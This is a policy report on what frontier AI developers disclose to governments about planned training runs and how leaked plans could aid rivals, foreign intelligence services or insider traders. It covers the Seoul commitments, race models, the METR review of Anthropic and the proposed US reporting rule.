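# Leaks of AI development plans reported to governments, and how that information is protected

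## What AI developers tell governments before a model is released

Companies that build the most capable AI models give governments some information about those models before the public hears of them. It can include when a company will start training its next model, how much computing power it will use, what abilities it expects the model to have and what steps it is taking to prevent theft. Governments ask for this information so that they can prepare for new capabilities and check that developers are managing the risks. They have to protect it because companies regard much of it as commercially sensitive and parts of it would help a spy or a saboteur. As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented leak of a developer's training plans from a government, so any estimate of the danger has to be based on the rules and systems that protect the information and on what has happened to similar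 material.

### From plan to release

The companies concerned develop frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable at the time. These models learn from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. They learn during a training run, which often lasts months. A large computing cluster feeds the model data and adjusts its internal settings to correct its mistakes.

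*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They refine this base model in post-training, alternating between further training and tests until it meets their specifications. They then connect it to other software, such as a chat interface and content filters, and deploy it to customers or only to their own staff. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

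Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is roughly the number of chips times the useful operations each chip performs per second times the length of the run in seconds. For example, a hypothetical run on 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Regulators have used this total as a rough guide to how capable, and so how risky, a model may be. A 2023 US executive order initially set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, and at 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*).

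A government can learn of a model at any of these stages, but until recently it usually learned at the last. Haydn Belfield (2025), a researcher at the University of Cambridge, writes in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that only a year earlier, states had no warning of a powerful new model until the company announced it on its blog. Notice before training gives a government the most time. Companies may also use a model internally between training and release. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, find that developers increasingly use highly capable models to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. They want developers to disclose what those models can do, how staff use them, and which safeguards and internal rules apply. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy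 proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, proposed in October 2026 that firms be required to disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The policy archive AGORA reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In paragraph I, the companies undertake to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate, before and during training". In paragraph VII, they promise to be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to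 society. They should still share what they cannot publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for OpenAI is the United States.

The commitments are voluntary. They contain no list of items to report, no timetable, and no rule on how a government should keep what it receives. Four more companies had joined by December 2025, and twelve companies had published safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the evaluation organisation METR.

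Those policies do not necessarily make the promise firmer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, under which the company "aims to" tell the authorities about a model's characteristics, its test results and the plans for reducing its risks. This applies only when a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and poses an unmitigated material risk to public safety. The paper gives the company half marks on this point because the wording is vague. A government that relied on such a promise would not hear about a dangerous model until after the company had begun training it.

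### What a company could report before training

Paragraph VII does not specify what a company should share. Belfield lists eight kinds of information that a company could provide before a training run starts. He argues that reporting them would add little work, because a company has to settle all of them for its own planning anyway. That is a reasonable answer to complaints about paperwork, but the harder objections concern who else might see the information, and they differ from item to item.

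The first items AI developers report to governments are the expected start and end dates of training. Knowing these dates, a government testing body could have staff free when the model is ready, which might speed up the evaluation, and government cybersecurity teams could time their support. Schools, universities and job centres could also prepare if the dates were public. Companies may fear that a competitor would use the dates to work out when a product will appear, and perhaps how good and how costly it will be, and then change its own plans to beat them.

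Officials could use a developer's expected training compute to tell whether a run will cross a threshold that triggers closer scrutiny, and to roughly estimate the model's capability and the energy needed to train it. Compute is a significant part of the total cost, so a rival who learned the figure would learn something about the developer's spending and ambitions.

A description of the training data could help officials anticipate particular dangers. If the data include biological sequences, the model may acquire abilities useful in both medicine and weapons-making. Officials would also want to know what the developer has done to prevent data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted examples. Companies keep their datasets secret because competitors may not have them or even know they exist. Belfield also mentions critics' allegation that companies want to avoid revealing copyrighted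 material in the data and supplying evidence for lawsuits.

The developer's own forecast of what the model will be able to do, and of whether it will approach a risk threshold, is probably the most useful item for a government that wants to prepare. Because a forecast can be wrong or biased, Belfield suggests checking it against the dates, compute and data using scaling laws, which are patterns researchers have found between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it. Officials have some reason to trust the four items if they are consistent, and can ask why if they are not. A competitor who obtained the report could make the same calculations, which is one reason companies may want the forecast kept private.

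Training sometimes has unexpected results, so the list also includes the company's plan for monitoring capabilities and risks during the run. The plan would reassure a government that the company will notice a dangerous change and act on it, but too much detail could reveal weaknesses to attackers.

The next item is the computing cluster's location, owner, main energy source and total computing power. Governments want to know about any frontier training run on their territory, and they can better assess threats to a site if they know where it is. Companies may worry about revealing their costs, and publication could help someone plan a cyberattack. Belfield doubts that locations will stay secret. He argues that a cluster drawing one gigawatt would be too big to be economical for anything except frontier training, and that satellite images can show gas turbines or a connection to a power plant.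 His point about frontier training has weakened since he made it. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have increasingly come from post-training and from computing power at the time of use. Developers therefore have more reason to run models on very large clusters as well as train them there, so an observer who finds a cluster may not know what it is running, or when.

Security measures cover buildings, staff and computer systems. A government could use information about them to judge whether a model is safe from sabotage, espionage and theft, and to see where a company needs help. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels. The highest is difficult to reach and would require stricter vetting of staff and tighter limits on access to hardware and software. The case for confidentiality is strongest for security measures, because a full description of them would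 help an attacker get past them.

The last item is the testing plan, which lists the internal teams and outside bodies that will test the model, the resources they will have, and how many weeks they will get. Testers could then reserve the time, and anyone could later check whether the company followed the plan. Belfield expects little resistance, because companies already publish much of this information after training. Naming the outside testers might make them targets for hackers, but there are so few that naming them would add little to the risk.

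### Who should receive what

For several items on the list, Belfield weighs the benefit to society against the commercial cost but doesn't decide whether they should be public or confidential, leaving that for later. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, separate public from confidential information more firmly. The table compares the two proposals.

| Information | Belfield | Kolt and colleagues |
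|---|---|---|
| Plans for a training run | Weigh public benefit against commercial cost for dates, compute, data and expected capability | Government only; the category covers upcoming runs, including compute and data, but does not name dates |
| Location of the cluster | Weigh in the same way; full details to trusted recipients only where publication would raise risk | Government only |
| Security measures | A public statement that they are sufficient; full details to trusted recipients | Government, participating developers and independent experts |
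| Testing | Testers, resources and time can be public | Results to government, participating developers and independent experts |

The two papers differ most over the plans. Belfield sees value in letting the public know that a powerful model is coming. Kolt and colleagues are more concerned that commercially sensitive information will reach competitors. They would let other developers see only material on risks and safeguards, and only if those developers contribute reports too. They admit that the boundary is blurred, since a new safety technique may also be a commercial advantage. Competition law is another reason to route information through a government. Belfield thinks that reporting sensitive information to a government or publishing it should not raise antitrust concerns, but that sharing it privately with a few selected rivals could.

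Both papers propose that sensitive information go to the government. Belfield calls home governments trusted actors but does not examine what would happen if one failed to keep the information safe.

### Plans, test results and access to the model

A government may have a company's plans, a model's test results, or access that lets government staff use the model. Plans describe what the company intends to do, such as the date of a training run, the compute it will use and the capability the company expects. This section is mainly about plans. Here, "advance report" means information that a government receives about a model before the model is trained or released, including planned dates.

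The harm a leak could do depends on what is leaked. A stolen plan reveals what a company intends to do and when, but this information loses much of its value once the company has done it. Test results can stay dangerous for longer, for example if they describe how a model helped with a biological weapon. Stealing the model itself would give the thief the product of the whole training run.

Most of the recent cooperation in the United States concerns access to models for testing. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before deployment (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements and renegotiated them. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, including some of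 unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. An agency can test a finished model without having known when its training began.

Giving the government early access to a model can reveal part of the developer's plans. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary framework for such access. Under it, developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other trusted partners, so officials who receive a model can guess roughly when the company plans to release it. The framework is also meant to let developers consult the government about models still "under development".

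Some proposals would require developers to tell governments much more about their plans. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes first requiring developers to notify the government of every planned frontier training run. As risks rise, a company might have to submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence on expected capabilities, information security and testing. Eventually it might need approval in advance, as it would for a rocket launch or certain high-risk biological experiments. Each step would give regulators more control and also put more detail about the company's next model into government files.

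### The reporting regimes

A reporting regime is a set of rules, voluntary or binding, under which developers give information to a government body. The first US federal example was a mandatory survey that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent to developers in January 2024. That September, BIS proposed quarterly reports covering the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). CAISI's voluntary agreements provide for testing before deployment. The framework under the 2026 executive order is also voluntary, and the White House finalised it in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Under the EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models, developers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Charnock and colleagues say that the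 EU code and two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require private periodic reports.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires a company to give its training plans to the government.

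### Exposure and misuse

Reported information can cause harm through exposure or misuse. Exposure means that the information reaches someone who is not entitled to it, as when a hacker copies an advance report from an agency's server or an official emails it to the wrong person. Misuse means that someone who is entitled to the information uses it for another purpose. For example, an official who is given a training date to schedule tests misuses it by buying shares based on it, even if nobody else learns the date. Kolt and colleagues draw a similar distinction, warning that malicious actors could intercept reports and that the intended recipients could misuse them.

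Onward disclosure happens when the body that received information passes it to another agency, a legislature, a court, a contractor or the public. It can lead to either harm, but it may also be lawful. It counts as exposure if the new recipient has no right to the information. Each additional recipient is also another place the information could leak from.

The two harms, exposure and misuse, call for different protection. Encryption and strong passwords make exposure less likely, but they do little against an official who has permission to open the file. Limits on the purposes for which officials may use a report, records of who opened it and penalties for abuse address misuse more directly. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could give some information only to certain agencies, which would reduce the opportunities for both harms. They also want the recipients to be independent,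 technically competent and secure, a combination they call a "muscle" that governments have yet to develop.

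## What a leaked training date reveals, and who could use it

If an advance report gives the training compute of a planned run and the speed of the cluster, anyone who reads it can work out roughly how long the run will last. With a start date, they can also estimate when training will end and, allowing time for testing, when the developer might release the model. Rival developers, foreign intelligence services and traders could all use that estimate, but they need different parts of the report and different degrees of precision.

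### Estimating the release date

A cluster's peak speed is the number of operations its chips could perform each second if they never had to wait. In practice they wait for data from other chips and stop when parts fail. Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that goes into useful training. The length of a run is therefore:

training time = training compute ÷ (peak cluster speed × utilisation)

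For example, a cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second and 40% utilisation would complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A hypothetical larger run of 5 × 10^27 operations, on a cluster with a peak speed of 10^21, would take about 145 days at the same utilisation. An outsider would probably have to guess the utilisation, but the resulting error is limited. The larger run would take 116 days at 50% and 193 days at 30%.

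If the developer started the larger run on 1 January 2027, it would end between 27 April and 13 July. The developer would then refine and test the model, which this example assumes takes 60 to 180 days. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* offers a little evidence on how long that stage lasts. It gives the months in which Anthropic finished training three models that were still unreleased on 5 November 2026. Anthropic finished the first in July, at least 97 days earlier. Some models are never released, including one from 2022 that the same article mentions.

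On these assumptions, the developer would release the model between 26 June 2027 and 9 January 2028. Other items in the same report would narrow this wide window.

| What the reader has | Training ends | Release window | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date, compute and cluster speed | 27 April to 13 July | 26 June to 9 January | 197 days |
| Start and end dates | 26 May | 25 July to 22 November | 120 days |
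| Both dates, and a plan allowing 90 to 120 days for later training and testing | 26 May | 24 August to 23 September | 30 days |

The testing plan narrows the window more than the end date does, although it looks like the least sensitive of the three. Belfield, who lists the weeks set aside for testers among the reportable items, expected companies to have little objection to sharing the plan. That may be right if the plan is kept separately, but not if the same file contains the training dates.

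The reader can also rearrange the formula to find a missing number. A run of 145 days on a cluster with a peak speed of 10^21 operations per second must use between 3.8 × 10^27 and 6.3 × 10^27 operations if utilisation is between 30% and 50%. An agency that deleted the compute figure before passing the report on would have hidden very little. If the report contains the dates, the compute and the cluster speed, a rival could calculate utilisation and learn how well the developer's engineers use their chips.

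It could also estimate the cost. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, the cluster has a million chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, running the cluster for 145 days would cost about $7 billion.

### What a rival could do with the date

Belfield's concern that competitors would change their release plans depends on how much of their schedules those competitors can still change. A rival that learned of the example run in January could not easily answer it with a new run of the same size, because it would need a free cluster and about five months, and would then have to test the result. It could much more easily rush out a model it had already trained.

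Suppose the rival had planned to release that model on 1 October and now wanted to do so before 24 August, the start of the narrowest window. With training already over, it could save the necessary 38 days only by shortening refinement, testing and launch preparation. A leak could therefore lead to weaker testing at a company whose own plans had not leaked. But a rival that had feared a launch in June might use the extra weeks to test more thoroughly.

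No leak of this kind has been documented, so nobody has observed which reaction is more common. The best guide is a small body of theoretical work on races to build dangerous technology.

### Why knowing a rival's progress can reduce safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

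A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, skill gaps between teams tend to be large, so a team is less likely to overtake a more skilled one by skipping precautions.

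Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium for three cases that differ in what the teams know. In the equilibrium, no team could do better by changing its safety level while the others kept theirs.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. For example, two teams might have an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3 between them. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.3. It would then have a nearly 30% chance of success, which it would prefer to losing. The leader can prevent this by cutting its safety level to 0.3, because the second team would then have to take no precautions at all to catch up and would be certain to cause a disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a close race is very dangerous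 even though the better team still wins.

When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can be careful because it is probably ahead, while a weak team takes more risk. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, up to the maximum. A winner that takes risks is therefore weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. If μ is large, the teams are less likely to both be weak than to be similar in strength.

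When the teams do not know their own capabilities, they all choose the same safety level, μ/(en), again capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. This is largely no longer true of companies that can forecast their next model's capability from its compute and data.

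With two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Learning about the rival raises the risk in the first setting and lowers it in the second. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, and in their model it is always safest if nobody knows anything. But they acknowledge that shared knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. They also warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to agree on limits.

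The result depends on strong assumptions: there is one race with one prize, the highest score always wins, only the winner's precautions matter, capabilities are fixed, and each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount. Real developers release one model after another, and some safety work makes a product better. A leak also differs from all three cases because the rival learns about the victim, who learns nothing in return and may not know that anything has leaked. A planned training run is also only indirect evidence of capability, since it might produce a disappointing model.

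### When openness makes a race safer

The assumption that the highest score always wins turns out to matter a great deal. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace it with luck. They study two states, each with a performance k equal to its capability minus its safety. The probability that state 1 wins is:

e^(m·k₁) ÷ (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

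Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and m is called decisiveness. If m is 0, both states are equally likely to win. As m grows, a small lead makes winning more likely, and when m is infinite the better performer always wins, as in the earlier model. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 65% chance when m is 6.

In this model, when capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut precautions to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is stronger only in very decisive races. In less decisive races, public knowledge makes the race safer because cutting precautions gives little advantage. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness (m) reaches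 about 6.

They illustrate the argument with history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States built quickly in response, and by 1961 it had 40 such missiles while the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented some of that build-up. It had the opposite effect when the launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, showed US leaders that a close rival had overtaken them. President Eisenhower then gave new priority to a satellite project that he had allowed to drift. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret, and its rivals did not start a race.

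These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they are weak evidence for the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private information, and the cases differed in other ways too. Sputnik publicly demonstrated a working technology. A leaked plan to train an AI model is much less convincing, and a rival might suspect that the developer had exaggerated it.

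Judging by the models, a leaked plan would put more pressure on developers to cut back on safety if it showed a close race than if it showed the rival a year behind. Enmity between rivals would also make a leak worse. A company that loses a product race to a domestic competitor loses sales, but it can still benefit from the technology and try again with its next model. A government may regard a foreign adversary's success as far worse. The same document could therefore do more harm if a foreign state obtained it than if a domestic competitor did, even if neither stole anything else.

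Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to races in which the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, as seems likely when several companies are training and using powerful models at once. When neither state knows its capability, this added risk leads both to take fewer precautions, because each bears the burden of its own precautions while the other shares the benefit.

### Choosing when and where to attack

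A foreign intelligence service could use a leaked advance report to plan an operation as well as to judge progress in the AI race. Belfield argues that early notice helps national cyber agencies protect a developer's datasets and cluster from espionage and sabotage. Much the same details would help an attacker, because the best target changes as training proceeds.

An intelligence service with a limited number of hidden entry points, each of which it might be able to use only once, would like to know which month to use them. An attacker who wants to plant corrupted examples has to reach the training data before the run starts. During the run, the cluster is the obvious target for sabotage. The cluster in the example above performs about 3.5 × 10^25 useful operations a day, and at $2 per chip per hour, each lost day costs $48 million. Theft becomes more attractive near the end, because a model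 copied earlier has not finished learning.

A training date would be much less useful to an attacker without a location. If a developer has several large clusters, the attacker needs to know which one will train the new model. An attacker who knew both the date and the location could also better choose where to recruit insiders or look for weaknesses in suppliers' equipment.

The date does not have to be exact for this purpose. Recruiting an employee may take many months, and an intruder already inside a network can wait, so the attacker loses almost nothing if training starts three weeks late. An intelligence service might also learn the date from the developer's own systems. A government's copy matters most when the developer protects its plans well and the government does not, because the government is then the easier target.

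### What a release date is worth to a trader

Traders need more precise information. On a prediction market such as Polymarket, people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens by a stated date and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a contract on the release of the example model by 30 September 2027 costs 50 cents. If each day in the window is equally likely, someone with the start date, compute and cluster speed would put the probability at 49% and have no reason to buy. Someone with both training dates would put it at 56%, which is a small advantage. Only someone who also had the testing plan could expect to double their money, because the whole 30-day window falls before the deadline, though a delay of a few weeks could still lose them the bet.

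People inside AI companies have better information than this, and there is evidence that some have bet on it. Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that a handful of accounts bet in December 2025 that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. The company released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000. The timing is suspicious, but lucky or well-informed outsiders could have made the same bets.

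OpenAI later dismissed an employee for using confidential company information in connection with prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a Wired report that the company did not disclose the employee's name or trades. The data firm Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts since March 2023, including bets on when GPT-5 and the video generator Sora would be released. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes the same findings. Unusual Whales used signs such as the age of the account and the size of the bet, which can suggest inside knowledge but not prove it. No public evidence connects the employee's breach of company rules to the flagged bets.

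The largest case involving an AI company concerns search data rather than AI releases. In May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. Prosecutors allege that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025 and made about $1.2 million. According to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026), the bets concerned confidential data on the year's most popular searches. Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). If the allegations are true, these markets are large enough for one person with a company's secrets to make a million dollars in two months.

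None of these cases involves an official who read a developer's advance report. The nearest parallel in government is the case of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier charged with using classified information about the raid to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, to place bets. He has pleaded not guilty. Laws and ethics rules restrict trading by officials, but employers have been slow to address prediction markets. The news outlet Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and funds for *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) and found that only a few, including OpenAI, had explicit rules.

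Betting on a secret can also reveal it to others. Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group, found 152 accounts that had made $8 million on military and defence markets and won 97.2% of their bets. David Szakonyi, a co-founder of the group, said that large traders and automated programs often copy unusual bets and that foreign intelligence agencies are probably watching too. An official who bet on a training date for profit might therefore tip off an adversary without contacting one. A sudden rise in the odds of an early release would be informative even if it didn't show why the trader was confident.

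Someone with leaked plans could make more money in the stock market than in a prediction market. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Earlier that month, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that the offering could be the largest ever. If a company is valued at $1 trillion, news that moves its share price by 1% changes its market value by $10 billion. Before the listing, a person with Anthropic's plans could bet on a prediction market or trade the shares of a listed partner or competitor. Now they can trade Anthropic's own shares, in much larger amounts and with less chance of being noticed.

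It is harder to say how much a release date would move the share price. Investors expect Anthropic to release new models regularly, so an ordinary date may be worth little, but a long delay or a forecast that the next model would be much better than expected could be worth a lot. The shares have traded only since November, so there is little record of how releases affect their price. A small trader would probably still profit more by using a leaked schedule to bet on the exact date in a prediction market.

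### How much outsiders already know

Satellites can show a large cluster's buildings and power equipment, permits may give its generating capacity, and journalists follow the biggest projects. If Belfield is right that locations will not stay secret, a government leak that gave only the address of a very large cluster would reveal very little. This supports part of the objection that government leaks matter less than this section suggests, because plans change and large clusters are impossible to hide.

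But none of these sources shows what the chips are doing. A satellite image of gas turbines can help an observer estimate a cluster's peak speed, which is one of the quantities in the formula, but it does not give a run's start date, its training compute or the developer's forecast of capability. A leaked report would supply these, and the observer could combine them with the public information. Public information about clusters therefore makes a leaked location less harmful, because the location is already known, but it makes a leaked start date more harmful, because more people can do the calculation.

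The press also sometimes reports on training. By 6 November 2026, anyone could read which months Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models. But that information was published after the runs had ended, and with Anthropic's agreement. An advance report would have contained the dates months earlier, when a rival still had time to respond and an attacker could still interfere.

Delays would reduce a leaked date's value most for traders. If the example developer finished a month late, a bet on a September release would probably lose. The same delay would matter less to a rival, which mainly needs to know the season, and hardly at all to an intelligence service. If developers had to update the government regularly, someone with continuing access to the files would also see each new date and could tell from the changes which projects were in trouble.

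### The evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report

The developers' behaviour also indicates what outsiders do not know. In 2026 Anthropic gave the evaluation organisation METR access to internal data so that METR could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR worked on the data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to KSL. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes METR's summary of the material, which included measurements of training compute, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. A detailed advance report would contain similar information. METR also interviewed about 15 staff. Even so, Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive.

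METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and their agreement let the company remove any non-public information from the public version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

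Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive. He also said that publishing them might give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

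This is good evidence that Anthropic believes its rivals lack important information, despite everything they can learn from satellites, released models and the press, but weaker evidence that the information would help them. A company about to sell shares has commercial reasons to keep its methods private, and outsiders can't inspect the redacted passages to check the explanation. METR had some protection against misleading cuts, because it kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also used its access to compare the company's private account of its risks with the public one. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning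 threshold. KSL quotes METR's view that the public report understated how much development was accelerating. The public has good reason to want information about the pace of development, though it might also help a competitor.

Anthropic did let METR publish the months when the three models, identified by code names, finished training. It evidently thought that rough dates for completed runs would do less damage than the measurements and methods behind them. That fits the calculations above, since a date is most useful before the run happens or when combined with other details. A leaked advance report would do the most harm if it also explained how the developer expected to get so much from its compute.

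Anthropic had negotiated beforehand the right to decide what METR published. Some of the removed material could still reach the government if Congress did what thezvi wants and demanded the full report and subpoenaed the company. Anthropic would then no longer have the final say over what became public.

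## Quarterly reports of planned training under the Defense Production Act

Anthropic could negotiate terms with METR because it had volunteered for the assessment, but AI developers had no such leverage under the first US regime that asked for their future plans. President Biden created that regime by executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. While the order was in force, BIS sent developers a compulsory survey and proposed that they report planned training runs every quarter. The quarterly reporting requirement never took effect, but the proposal details what companies would have told the government and when. BIS had not yet decided how to keep the information safe.

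### The order and the survey

In section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. The order's definition, which BIS repeated in the Federal Register, covered models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and worked in many contexts. They also had to be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to perform such tasks well. One example is a model that makes it much easier for non-experts to produce a biological weapon. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

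These companies had to report any "ongoing or planned activities" related to training such models, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and who held each model's weights (the numbers it has learned), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and flaws. They also had to report anything else that bore on the models' safety or on national security. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

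Public accounts of the reporting requirement focused on safety tests. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said developers now had to report vital information, "especially AI safety test results". *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) also put safety tests first in its summary. Developers can test only models that exist, but the requirement also covered "planned" training, so officials could ask about models that did not exist yet.

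The power to compel answers came from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president obtain information to study whether US industry can support the national defence. BIS had long used it to survey manufacturers about their finances, suppliers and research. To justify extending these surveys to AI, BIS said officials needed to know whether defence companies would have access to US models, whether those models were reliable enough for military equipment, whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them, and what adversaries might do with them.

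These purposes are broad, which makes misuse hard to define. For example, BIS wanted to know whether the government should stimulate development of particular types of model. In *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers and Cloud Computing*, the law firm Wilson Sonsini took this to mean that the reports might lead to government funding. An official who read one developer's plans and then recommended a subsidy for its competitor could therefore claim to be using the information as intended.

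BIS sent the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline. Companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning to develop these models had to answer it. BIS says the survey gathered the information section 4.2 called for. Later comments from a trade association suggest that BIS also asked for scores on standard AI tests and about the role of outside evaluators and the possibility of pausing development. According to Wilson Sonsini, Commerce had collected initial responses from major AI developers and computing providers by September. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the exercise a "pilot survey".

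### What would trigger a report

BIS published its proposed rule on 11 September 2024 and gave the public until 11 October to comment. The rule would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. They would have had to notify BIS if they were doing either of two things or planned to do so within six months:

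- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training, and connections faster than 300 gigabits per second

BIS counted one multiplication followed by one addition as two operations, so that different counting methods would not make companies' totals differ by a factor of two. It counted both the initial run and later refinement of a model as training. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

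The two thresholds match fairly well, since a cluster at the threshold could finish a run of the threshold size in about a month, as in the earlier example. But a company could also do the run in about 145 days on a cluster one-fifth as fast, and it would then have to report the run even though the cluster was below the threshold.

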